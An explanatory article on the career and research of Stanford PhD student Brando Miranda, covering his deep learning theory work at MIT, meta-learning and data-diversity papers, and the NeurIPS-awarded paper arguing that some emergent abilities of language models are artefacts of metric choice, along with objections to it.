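# Brando Miranda: career and research, from deep learning theory at MIT to a PhD at Stanford

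## Who is Brando Miranda, and how did he get from MIT to Stanford?

Brando Miranda is a machine learning researcher and a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, where Sanmi Koyejo supervises him. His best-known work is "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", which he wrote in 2023 with Koyejo and Rylan Schaeffer, the first author. The paper won an outstanding paper award that December at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in the field. Miranda's other research began with the theory of deep learning and moved on to training data. He now works on mathematics and software whose correctness a computer can check.

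Most of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose numerical settings an algorithm adjusts on example data until the outputs are close to the right ones. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. People use LLMs to answer questions, write code and reason. Researchers compare models by running them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. That rule, called a metric, turns a model's outputs into a score, such as the share of answers that are exactly right. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) traces many apparently sudden jumps in ability to researchers' choice of metric.

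Much of the public record of Miranda's career comes from Miranda himself. He has put several versions of his CV online, and they do not always agree. Pages at MIT and Stanford confirm the outline, but the CVs are the only source for the internships, the consultancies and many of the exact dates.

### MIT, 2010–2018

Miranda studied computer science and engineering at MIT from 2010 to 2014 for his bachelor's degree. According to an earlier, fuller version of his CV, his undergraduate thesis project under Samuel Madden developed methods for estimating groups in a very large database from a small sample. He proved that his estimators were unbiased and consistent (right on average, and approaching the true value as the sample grows), then tested them on synthetic data. His first machine learning job was a summer internship at Adobe in 2013, where he worked on software that detects sentiment in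 Spanish text. The next summer, at the hosting company Rackspace, he built a proxy server for the Redis database.

He stayed at MIT for a Master of Engineering, from 2014 to 2016, and joined Tomaso Poggio's lab. Poggio is a professor in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences and a former director of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, an MIT research centre that the US National Science Foundation set up. According to the McGovern Institute, MIT's institute for brain research, the lab studies both the brain and the mathematics of learning. It is developing a quantitative theory of the ventral stream, the pathway in the visual cortex that underlies object recognition. Miranda worked on the mathematics, where Poggio has looked for the conditions under which a system that learns from examples will predict new cases correctly. Machine learning researchers call this generalisation.

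Miranda (2016), in *Training hierarchical networks for function approximation*, started from a theory of Poggio and colleagues that deep convolutional networks, a type of neural network common in image recognition, can be equivalent to layered networks of radial basis functions. A radial basis function measures how close an input lies to a chosen centre. In the Gaussian version, for an input x, a centre t and a width σ, the output is

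exp(−‖x − t‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. If the theory holds, it is natural to ask whether such networks can learn by the same method as ordinary ones. That method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to change each setting so as to reduce the error, takes a short step in that direction and repeats.

Miranda found that a single layer was fairly easy to train if the starting values and the width σ were well chosen. Some sensitivity to these choices would be expected, because a Gaussian unit is almost flat far from its centre and gives the training method almost no slope to follow. The thesis left the training of several stacked layers as an open question, but Miranda reported that he had located the obstacle. He later described it on his CV as a new source of "vanishing gradient", meaning that the error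 signal shrinks to nearly nothing before it reaches the settings that need changing. To see what depth contributes, the thesis also compared the Gaussian networks with standard deep ones on compositional functions, which feed the output of one simple function into another. Miranda pursued the same question in his later theory papers with Poggio's group.

The MIT library holds the 60-page thesis under the title above. Miranda lists it on his current CV as "Function Approximation with Deep Neural and Gaussian Networks". The degree, year, supervisor and subject all match, so both titles evidently refer to the same thesis.

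Miranda says he was a research assistant at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines from June 2015, midway through his master's, to September 2018. The centre's page *Tomaso Poggio* lists him as a past advisee of Poggio's and a research assistant but gives no dates. Miranda also supervised students at the centre, four of whom are listed on its page *Brando Miranda*.

### Illinois, and a supervisor who moved

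In September 2018 Miranda began a PhD at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under Koyejo, who also supervised the Stanford PhD he began four years later. His main subject at Illinois was meta-learning, training a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. In *Brando Miranda*, his official Stanford University profile, he says he chose it because he wants to bring AI closer to artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the breadth of human ability, and he thinks such a system must be able to use what it already knows to adapt to new tasks. The earlier CV also lists program synthesis (getting a machine to write programs) and theorem proving among his interests at Illinois, well before either became his main work.

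Koyejo trained as an electrical engineer and turned to machine learning during his doctorate at the University of Texas. He then spent three years at Stanford as a research associate in psychology before starting his own laboratory in Illinois. He works on trustworthy machine learning, which covers the accuracy, privacy, robustness and fairness of models, with applications in healthcare and neuroimaging. In *Sanmi Koyejo*, an interview for The Africa I Know, he said he was interested in "the role of measurement, the quantities we choose to focus on", and in how those choices shape researchers' understanding of a problem. The 2023 paper on emergent abilities, which came after the interview, applies much the same concern to language models.

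In the interview, Koyejo also said that he was at Google, on leave from Illinois, and would move to Stanford in September 2022. Stanford Medicine's *Sanmi Koyejo* confirms that he had been an associate professor at Illinois, and Koyejo's *Bio* still lists an adjunct post there alongside his Stanford one. Stanford admitted Miranda to its doctoral programme that same autumn, so it seems safe to infer that he followed his supervisor, although neither has said so in these accounts.

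The date Miranda left Illinois is less certain. His current long CV and his short one, in which he calls himself a "Ph.D. Student" at Illinois, both give May 2022, but the earlier CV gives 2021. The university pages confirm only the Stanford date. May 2022 is more likely, since it appears in two of the three CVs and leaves no unexplained year before Stanford. Miranda claims no degree from Illinois and counts his PhD from 2022. The Stanford dates alone therefore suggest a four-year doctorate, but by 2026 he had been a graduate student under Koyejo for nearly eight years.

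Koyejo leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research group (STAIR). He explains on his Stanford Engineering page, *Sanmi Koyejo*, that the group studies how to ensure privacy, robustness and fairness in applications that affect people. His more recent biography focuses on the science of evaluating AI, i.e., what a test of a model measures and how far one can trust it. Miranda's emphasis has also shifted. His profile on the STAIR site mentions training data, meta-learning, theorem proving and brain-inspired AI. The biography on his personal site, *Brando Miranda*, begins with formal mathematics and software verification, followed by the evaluation of mathematical reasoning in LLMs. It no longer includes brain-inspired AI, the interest closest to Poggio's laboratory.

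### Work in industry

Miranda was a research intern at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, in the summers of 2021 and 2022. In 2021 he studied how well Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, can infer the type of data each part of a program handles. In 2022 he tested whether Transformers could predict formal proofs in Coq, a language that lets a computer check each step. The 2022 project is the earliest dated project on his CVs to combine language models with machine-checked proof.

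From October to December 2023, Miranda worked remotely as a consultant to the start-up Morph Labs. He contributed to Morph Prover, a model for writing proofs in the language Lean, and built the database behind Moogle, a search engine for Lean's mathematical library. That year he also advised Wise Agents, a Stanford spin-out that applies AI agents to sales.

From June to September 2024 he was an applied scientist intern at Amazon Web Services in Cupertino, California, where he applied LLMs to proof and verification in Lean. The evidence for this position is weaker than for the others. Both current CVs list it, but the earlier version doesn't, even though it includes papers from 2025 and so must have been written after the internship. The omission is only weak evidence against the internship, and nothing else in the record contradicts it.

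### Teaching and the Stanford AI for Lean group

At MIT, Miranda was a teaching assistant for five consecutive terms, from autumn 2014 to autumn 2016. He began with mathematics for computer science, went on to machine learning and two algorithms courses, and finished with the statistical learning theory course that Poggio taught with Lorenzo Rosasco. In Illinois, he assisted with a machine learning course in autumn 2020 and was responsible for problem sets and exam design. At Stanford, in 2023 and 2024, he worked on Michael Bernstein's course "How to Do CS Research". He assisted for three quarters and was formally in charge of the spring offering as instructor of record. By his account, student projects he mentored there led to two workshop publications.

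Since 2025 he has also helped to run Stanford AI for Lean, a student research community whose members read papers together, learn Lean and build tools for it. The group has close ties to Koyejo's laboratory. In spring 2026 it had roughly 90 members on Discord, and 12 to 15 people came to the weekly meetings. Miranda is the contact for collaborations and has made public tutorial videos for beginners. He now describes himself as co-founder and president, while the earlier CV lists him only as a "founding member". He may have become president in between.

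### Honours, and his position in 2026

Miranda has held fellowships through most of his graduate career. In Illinois these included a Sloan Scholarship and a Grainger Engineering fellowship in 2018–2019, then the computer science department's Saburo Muroga fellowship in 2019–2020. The Ford Foundation gave him an honourable mention in its predoctoral competition in 2020 and 2021. When he entered Stanford, he received a School of Engineering fellowship and became an EDGE Scholar, under a university programme that offers doctoral students mentoring and a stipend. His Stanford profile also lists the Muroga, Ford and Stanford awards, while the Sloan and Grainger awards are sourced from his CVs.

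Miranda also reports two later distinctions. The organisers of ICML, another leading machine learning conference, named him a "Silver Reviewer" in May 2026 for his reviews of submissions. The same year, Math Inc., a company that works on AI for formal mathematics, offered him a place as an inaugural "Veritas Scholar". He declined it and gives no reason on his CV or site.

As of December 2026, Miranda is best described as a Stanford doctoral student near the end of his degree. His CVs list the PhD as "2022-2026 (expected)", and the longer one includes a citation count dated 14 May 2026, the latest dated evidence of his status. Stanford's profile and the STAIR page both list him as a current student, but neither is dated. Those pages and his own site show no sign of a completed thesis, a defence or a new post, though he may have finished since the spring without updating them.

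Miranda was still working on 9 June 2026, when he posted *Score Matching*, a draft essay on energy-based models, on his Stanford site. He hopes to apply these models to proof in Lean. An energy-based model assigns each possible configuration x an energy E(x), which is low for plausible configurations. The probability of x is p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is a sum over all configurations and usually far too large to calculate. Because Z does not depend on x, it drops out of the slope of log p(x) with respect to x, so one can train the model by matching slopes instead of probabilities. Aapo Hyvärinen introduced this method in 2005. Miranda contributes a set of proposed experiments, chiefly on whether newer training algorithms change what the method can learn or only how fast it learns.

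## What did he study before large language models?

At MIT, Miranda worked on the mathematics of deep networks as one of several co-authors in Poggio's group. He then led a series of papers with Koyejo on meta-learning and the variety of training data, at Illinois and in his first year at Stanford.

### When depth helps

A trained network computes a function, such as one from the pixels of an image to a label. Approximation theory studies how large a network must be to come within some error ε of a target function for every possible input. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of input variables, a problem mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. For example, sampling a function at intervals of 0.1 between 0 and 1 in each variable takes about 10 points for one variable and about 100 million for eight.

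*Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) reviews and extends results on how deep networks can avoid needing exponentially more units as the number of inputs grows. Miranda was the fourth of five authors. The paper begins with shallow networks, which have a single layer of units between input and output. If all one knows about the target function is that it has n inputs and that its derivatives up to order m are continuous and bounded, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units to approximate it to within ε. No reasonable method that has to work for every such function can do better.

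The main theorem concerns functions built from two-variable parts. With eight inputs, such a function might be

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))).

The n − 1 = 7 parts here form a tree. A deep network of the same shape can have a separate group of units to approximate each part. Each part is a function of only two variables, so its group needs about ε^(−2/m) units. Errors pass up the tree, but because the parts are smooth, the final error stays within a constant multiple of ε. The whole network therefore needs about (n − 1)·ε^(−2/m) units.

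Ignoring constants, for n = 8, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs 0.1^(−4) = 10,000 units and the deep one needs 7 × 0.1^(−1) = 70. With 16 inputs, the shallow network needs 100 million units and the deep one needs 150.

This advantage depends on the target function having the right structure. The network's wiring must also contain the function's tree, although it may have extra connections. The authors thought many real problems would qualify, since objects consist of parts and sentences consist of words, but this analogy, while plausible, doesn't prove it. The figure for shallow networks is a worst case over all smooth functions, so it doesn't show that any particular tree-shaped function is hard for a shallow network. The review cites separate examples of particular functions, by Matus Telgarsky and by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, where the gap is provably exponential.

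The earlier memo version (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) also includes a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights (the adjustable settings). The team trained five-layer networks that used local patches, with and without shared weights. Both kinds did significantly better than networks without local patches, which supports the team's view that locality matters more than weight sharing.

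The theorem guarantees that a small deep network exists, but not that training will find it. A later statistical survey, *Deep learning* (2021), notes that none of the results it covers gives reason to think depth helps with training or generalisation. According to his CV, the *International Journal of Automation and Computing*, which published the review, gave it a "Most Cited Paper" certificate in December 2019.

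### Why large networks don't overfit

Poggio's group then studied generalisation, which is how well a model predicts new cases. A model with more weights than training examples can memorise the examples, so according to traditional statistics it should predict new cases badly. Deep networks often have far more weights than examples, and they can even fit images with randomly shuffled labels, where there is nothing to learn. Yet the same networks predict new cases well when trained on the correct labels.

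Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), with Miranda as fourth of eight authors, argued in *Theory of Deep Learning III* that the explanation lies in the training method. When many different weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent tends to reach some rather than others. For a linear model with squared error and a suitable starting point, it converges to the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). In classification, this is also the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary between classes is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Researchers call this tendency implicit regularisation.

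These facts about linear models were already known, and the authors tried to extend them to deep networks. They argued that near a point of zero training error, the error surface resembles a valley with curved walls and a flat floor, where gradient descent behaves much as it would for a linear model. To test this, they trained a five-layer network until it classified every training image correctly, then added random noise to its weights after every 100 passes through the data. Each time, further training brought the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) back down, but the norm of the weights kept growing and the loss on new images rose. This fits the valley picture, since gradient descent undoes a push up the walls but not a push along the floor. The experiment doesn't show that the network had reached a maximum-margin solution before the noise was added, and the authors described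 their level of rigour as that "of a physicist (not a mathematician)".

*Theory IIIb*, a follow-up from June 2018, made the stronger claim that the maximum-margin results extend to deep networks "and thus resolve the puzzle". Miranda was third of six authors on that paper and third of seven on *Theory III* (2019), which replaced the earlier versions.

In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) studied a narrower question, why two networks with the same design and the same training loss can perform differently on new data. Miranda was second of the five authors.

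They created such networks on purpose. In the main experiment, they trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes with a share of the labels scrambled, then for 80 passes with the correct labels. From each run they kept the version whose training loss was closest to 0.006. All of these networks classified every training image correctly, but the more labels they had scrambled, the worse the network did on new images. Larger random starting weights had a similar effect.

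The explanation the authors offered concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which falls as a network assigns more probability to the right answer. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering this loss just by scaling up the weights, without changing a single answer. In the networks they studied,

f(W; x) = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_K · f(W̃; x),

where ρ_k is the norm of the weights in layer k and W̃ stands for the weights after dividing each layer by its norm. The team made this division and measured the losses again. Before it, they saw no clear relation between training and test loss. Afterwards the points lay almost exactly on a line. For a three-layer network with 154,464 weights and 50,000 training images, the slope was 0.836, the intercept 0.377 and R² 0.9998, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

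That fit is less impressive than it looks, because dividing by the norms shrinks the outputs almost to zero. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average output for the most likely class fell from about 60 to 0.027. The network then gives all ten classes nearly equal probability, so its loss on both training and test images is close to ln 10 ≈ 2.303, the value for guessing. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the point where both losses equal that value, since 0.836 × 2.303 + 0.377 ≈ 2.302. Networks trained on random labels also had similar training and test losses, although they classified every training image correctly and did no better than chance on new ones. Liao and colleagues addressed the small values in an appendix, saying that the differences between networks were reproducible and far larger than rounding error. That rules out numerical noise, but the closeness of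 the two losses is still weak evidence of generalisation.

Later work also found evidence against a related claim in the paper, that the product of the layers' norms measures a network's capacity and that, at equal training loss, a larger product means worse test performance. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) reports large-scale experiments in which most measures of this family were negatively correlated with generalisation. It also warns that studies of only a few models can mislead. In *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021), measures based on two common matrix norms, including the one Liao and colleagues mainly used, again did consistently worse than the alternatives.

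Implicit regularisation has held up better, and recent reviews still treat it as central. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), for example, places it among the assumptions that lead a model to prefer one solution over another. But *Compressive Sensing* (2026) reports "only partial results for simplified models" so far, so the 2018 claim to have resolved the puzzle looks premature. Poggio's group also maintained that the puzzle posed no fundamental problem for classical learning theory, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It reproduces the supposedly strange behaviour in simple linear models and attributes it to "soft" preferences, which favour some solutions without ruling out the rest.

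### Meta-learning and the variety of tasks

In Illinois, Miranda moved on to meta-learning, which researchers had mainly applied to few-shot tests. In a typical test, the model gets five labelled images from each of five unfamiliar classes and must then sort new images into those classes.

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains for this situation directly. It looks for starting weights θ from which a few training steps are enough. An inner loop takes one task and adapts the weights to its few examples, in the simplest case with a single step of size α:

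θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ).

An outer loop then measures the error of the adapted weights θ′ on other examples of the same task, and changes θ to reduce the average error over many tasks. The starting weights don't need to do any task well before adapting, as long as they adapt quickly.

Ordinary pre-training is simpler than meta-learning. Researchers pool the classes from all the training tasks and train a single classifier on them, then refit only the last layer for each new task. In 2020 Yonglong Tian and colleagues reported that this approach could match or beat many elaborate meta-learning methods, which raised the question of what meta-learning added.

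Miranda was suspicious of earlier studies because they had compared methods on different network designs, and because their benchmark tasks might have been so similar that learning to adapt made no difference. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021), an early version of this argument, conjectures that meta-learning succeeds when tasks are more varied but still have something useful in common.

Testing this required a measure of variety. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, proposed the diversity coefficient, with Miranda as first of four authors. It builds on Task2Vec, an existing method for turning a task into a list of numbers, or embedding. One takes a fixed "probe" network and refits its last layer to the task. For each weight wᵢ one then computes

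Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²],

which is large if a small change in that weight would change the network's predictions a great deal. The list of these values is the task's embedding. The distance between two embeddings u and v is the cosine distance, 1 − u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). It is 0 if two tasks depend on the same weights in the same proportions and 1 if they depend on entirely different ones. The diversity coefficient is the average distance over many pairs of tasks.

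On two popular benchmarks, MiniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, the coefficient was between 0.062 and 0.117, depending on the probe network, which the authors called low. They then compared the two methods using the same network design and optimiser, training every model until it stopped improving. In one comparison on MiniImageNet, MAML reached 62.4% accuracy and pre-training 60.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Changing the network's width didn't produce a clear difference either. The authors concluded that the methods were equivalent when diversity was low, though the margins of about 1.5 points on each side mean there could still be a small real difference. In a synthetic test with higher diversity, pre-training did better.

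In the sequel, *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (2023), Miranda, Yu and colleagues extended the comparison to 21 few-shot benchmarks and found the opposite at high diversity. Miranda was again the first author, this time of five. The team divided the image benchmarks at a diversity coefficient of 0.146, roughly the average, and measured each effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two average accuracies divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. They counted a difference of less than one percentage point as no difference.

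| Diversity | Pre-training better | MAML better | No difference | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.091, favouring pre-training |
| High | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.105, favouring MAML |

Both averages are well below the threshold for a "small" effect, as the paper acknowledges. The low-diversity average hides large effects in opposite directions, from 1.33 in favour of pre-training on a dataset of textures to 1.04 in favour of MAML on a dataset of bird species. Something other than diversity must explain those results. The high-diversity average leaves out the 18 comparisons that counted as no difference, and including them reduces it to about 0.035.

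The results support the modest claim that pre-training isn't always better, but they are too weak to establish that diversity determines which method does better, particularly as the 2022 synthetic test pointed the other way. MAML also needs more memory and is harder to train, so a tiny gain in accuracy would seldom justify using it. Miranda lists the 2023 paper and a 2025 follow-up as preprints. He is the last of three authors on the follow-up, and its title refers to MAML's "Superior Data Diversity Utilization".

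### The same measure applied to text

In *Beyond Scale* (2023), Miranda, Alycia Lee and colleagues applied the coefficient, which had been used on image tasks, to the text used to train language models. Miranda and Lee, who was also at Stanford, were equal first authors. Developers at the time concentrated on the size of models and datasets, and the researchers argued that they should also measure how varied the data was. They used batches of text in place of tasks. Their probe was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and they refitted its last layer to predict the next token in each batch.

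The team also improved the measure's scale. Text made almost entirely of one repeated token scored 0.05, and tokens drawn uniformly at random scored 0.40. Real training datasets fell between these scores, from 0.15 for a collection of US medical research grants to 0.25 for a large sample of web pages. In artificial text, the coefficient rose with the number of underlying topics and the size of the vocabulary, as expected for a measure of variety.

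To test whether more varied data improves a model, the team trained language models from scratch on US patents (coefficient 0.158), abstracts of medical papers (0.168) and a mixture of the two (0.195). Within each comparison, the models had the same size, settings and number of training tokens. The team reported 44 models, from 51 million to 7 billion weights, although the largest was trained on only about 6 million tokens, far too few to train it properly. Loss on general web text fell as the coefficient rose. For the GPT-2 models, a straight line accounted for about 80% of the variation in loss on average.

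The paper called this causal evidence because its authors had chosen the training data themselves instead of comparing existing models. But they changed the subject matter along with the diversity. A mixture of patents and medical abstracts may prepare a model for general web text simply because it covers more of the same topics, and three datasets aren't enough to distinguish that from an effect of diversity itself. A higher coefficient also isn't always better, since random tokens have the highest one and would teach a model nothing about language. The paper's more cautious description of diversity, as one aspect of data quality, is easier to defend.

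## What did he and his co-authors show about emergent abilities, and has it held up?

By 2022, researchers had noticed that language models often failed at a task across a wide range of sizes and then, at some larger size, began to succeed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This worried people concerned with AI safety, because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

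In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that in many of these cases the models had been improving steadily, and the researchers' choice of metric made the improvement look sudden. That argument has held up well. Some people went further and concluded that new abilities will be predictable. That remains unproven, and later papers by the same three researchers help explain why forecasting is so difficult.

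### How steady improvement can look sudden

The argument starts from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power. In the paper's example, the cross-entropy loss per token depends on the number of weights N as

loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability that the model gets a token right is then p = exp(−loss), which rises just as smoothly.

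Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, and that errors on different tokens are independent. The probability that the whole answer is right is p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

| Probability that each token is right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one from each row to the next, but the share of perfect answers rises by 14 percentage points and then by 42.

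Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.2, the model gets about one answer in 3,000 completely right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test. If researchers have also tested only a few large models, the graph lacks the points that would show a gradual rise.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can turn a 0 into a 1. The Brier score changes gradually. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to what happened.

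Miranda and his co-authors acknowledged that errors on different tokens aren't independent, and said that their argument didn't need this exact scaling law. The formula also explains less about sharpness than it first appears to. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, Miranda said that one should expect sharp jumps even for one-token answers, and even sharper ones for longer answers. But on the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic axis, a larger L only moves the accuracy curve to the right. Its steepness depends on α. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes a model about 22 times larger when α = −1, but only 1.4 times larger when α = −10. A near-vertical jump therefore still requires the loss on that task to fall quickly, which has to be tested by experiment.

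### The three tests

The first test used four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Schaeffer and his co-authors gave the models two worked examples, then had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest size, as earlier papers had reported. The team then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, and found that performance improved gradually with size.

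They also generated more test questions, and with these even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the earlier scores of zero came partly from small test sets. The paper's description of the improvement as "predictable" is less well supported, because four data points are too few to establish the shape of a curve and nobody used the smaller models to forecast the largest model's performance.

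The second test used BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Its creators had already noticed that cross-entropy could improve smoothly on a task where accuracy jumped, and had discussed whether the metric was partly responsible. If so, jumps should occur mainly under certain metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps with a score that is high when the gap between the best and worst results is large compared with the typical step from one model size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92% of the cases on it came from two metrics, the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score and one that required the output to match the target text exactly.

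The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. For a more direct comparison, Miranda and his co-authors kept the tasks and models the same and changed the metric. When they switched from the multiple-choice score to the Brier score on tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump, the jumps disappeared. They also suspected that some reported jumps were luck. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give roughly 88,000 combinations to search (they put the number at about a million), and a few will probably look abrupt by chance.

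In the third test, the researchers tried to create emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group of up to five correctly. Miranda compared this to an "interventional experiment", since the team changed only the metric and the jump appeared. The test proves that a metric can produce an apparent jump, but it can't show how many of the published jumps in language models arose that way.

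### Schaeffer's idea, and the paper's reception

Miranda told AIhub that Schaeffer, who was then on a trial period in Koyejo's laboratory, "should get credit for the idea and testing". Both students had been thinking about the problem, and they were taking a class in which the professors discussed emergent abilities. Schaeffer led the questioning, and neither student was satisfied with the answers. Koyejo also credited Schaeffer with the idea, according to the science magazine Nautilus. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Schaeffer conceived the research direction, collected the data, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Koyejo supervised, Miranda "also provided guidance", and all three helped write the paper.

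Schaeffer is a Stanford doctoral student who often challenges popular claims in machine learning. He has been an intern on Meta's Llama team and at Google DeepMind, according to Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), the page for a podcast interview. He and Miranda have continued to work together, and Miranda lists two joint papers from 2024. One is about images that bypass the safeguards of models that handle both images and text, and the other is about whether networks that predict brain activity well teach us anything about the brain.

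The three authors posted the mirage paper on 28 April 2023 (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023). It won one of the two outstanding paper awards in the main track at NeurIPS that year, when the conference received 13,300 submissions and accepted 3,540. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) printed the abstract but did not explain why the committee chose the paper.

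Miranda's CV lists coverage of the paper in the New York Times, Quanta and Forbes. The White House also cited it in *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 Economic Report of the President. The citation appears in a passage on the weaknesses of benchmarks, as a warning that the choice of metric can make improvement look sudden when it isn't. It is only a single clause, but it describes the finding accurately.

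Some of the publicity went further than the paper. A month before its release, an open letter with more than 1,000 signatories had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable "emergent capabilities". *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, suggested that readers could perhaps set this concern aside. It quoted Schaeffer as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper is much more careful. Its limitations section says that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some previously reported ones appear to be mirages.

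### Objections

Wei replied soon afterwards in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps smooth out under another metric, but he thought exact answers were often what mattered. In his view, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Miranda defended partial credit for arithmetic in his AIhub interview. He said a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, because we don't conclude from one mistake that the pupil can't do maths.

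Both are right for different purposes. Partial credit shows more about what a model is learning, but someone who relies on a sum or a computer program usually needs all of it to be correct. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the best metric may depend on what people want.

The same issue arises in reasoning. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, praises the paper but argues that not all emergence is a mirage. In its analogy, the height of an athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A long chain of reasoning is like a series of hurdles, and one mistake can ruin the result. The mathematics is the same as p^L, but here the all-or-nothing score reflects the task itself. One could in principle forecast success from the separate steps, but often nobody knows how to divide a hard problem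 into predictable steps before solving it.

Wei's other main objection was that a smooth metric is of limited use unless it helps predict the metric people care about. His team had found that cross-entropy was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but this hadn't enabled them to predict when the scores would rise. As a test, he proposed forecasting a large model's cross-entropy from small models and converting the forecast into a score for exact answers. He had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. The mirage paper had not tried it, because it rescored existing results.

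Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Wei gave the example of transcribing text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the cross-entropy has a large kink. On other BIG-Bench tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. In 2024 Du and colleagues reported that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. The Windows on Theory post described something similar in experiments on parity, the task of determining whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. The loss dropped abruptly along with the error rate, and only the network's weights showed gradual progress.

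These cases undermine the idea that a better metric will always reveal smooth progress, because that argument depends on the loss falling smoothly on the task, and sometimes it doesn't. They don't contradict the paper's own claim, which covers only *some* reported abilities. Researchers at Stanford were still debating this in March 2026. Slides from the ReFORM Reading Group, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), question whether many useful abilities depend smoothly on the probability of each token, and point out that abrupt transitions are very common in mathematics.

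### From explaining jumps to forecasting scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took up the forecasting problem in two later papers with other colleagues. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) devoted the first, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, to the question of why training loss is so much easier to predict than scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. Miranda was third of nine authors, and the paper appeared at ICML in 2025. The team tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and traced each score's calculation step by step.

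Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could write. Each option's probability is then divided by the options' total, so that their shares add up to 1. The model is scored as correct only if the right answer has the largest share. If the right answer among four has a share of 0.4, the model is correct when the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong when one of them has the remaining 0.6. Predicting how the score changes with scale therefore requires knowing how the model divides probability among the particular wrong answers, as well as how the right answer's probability grows.

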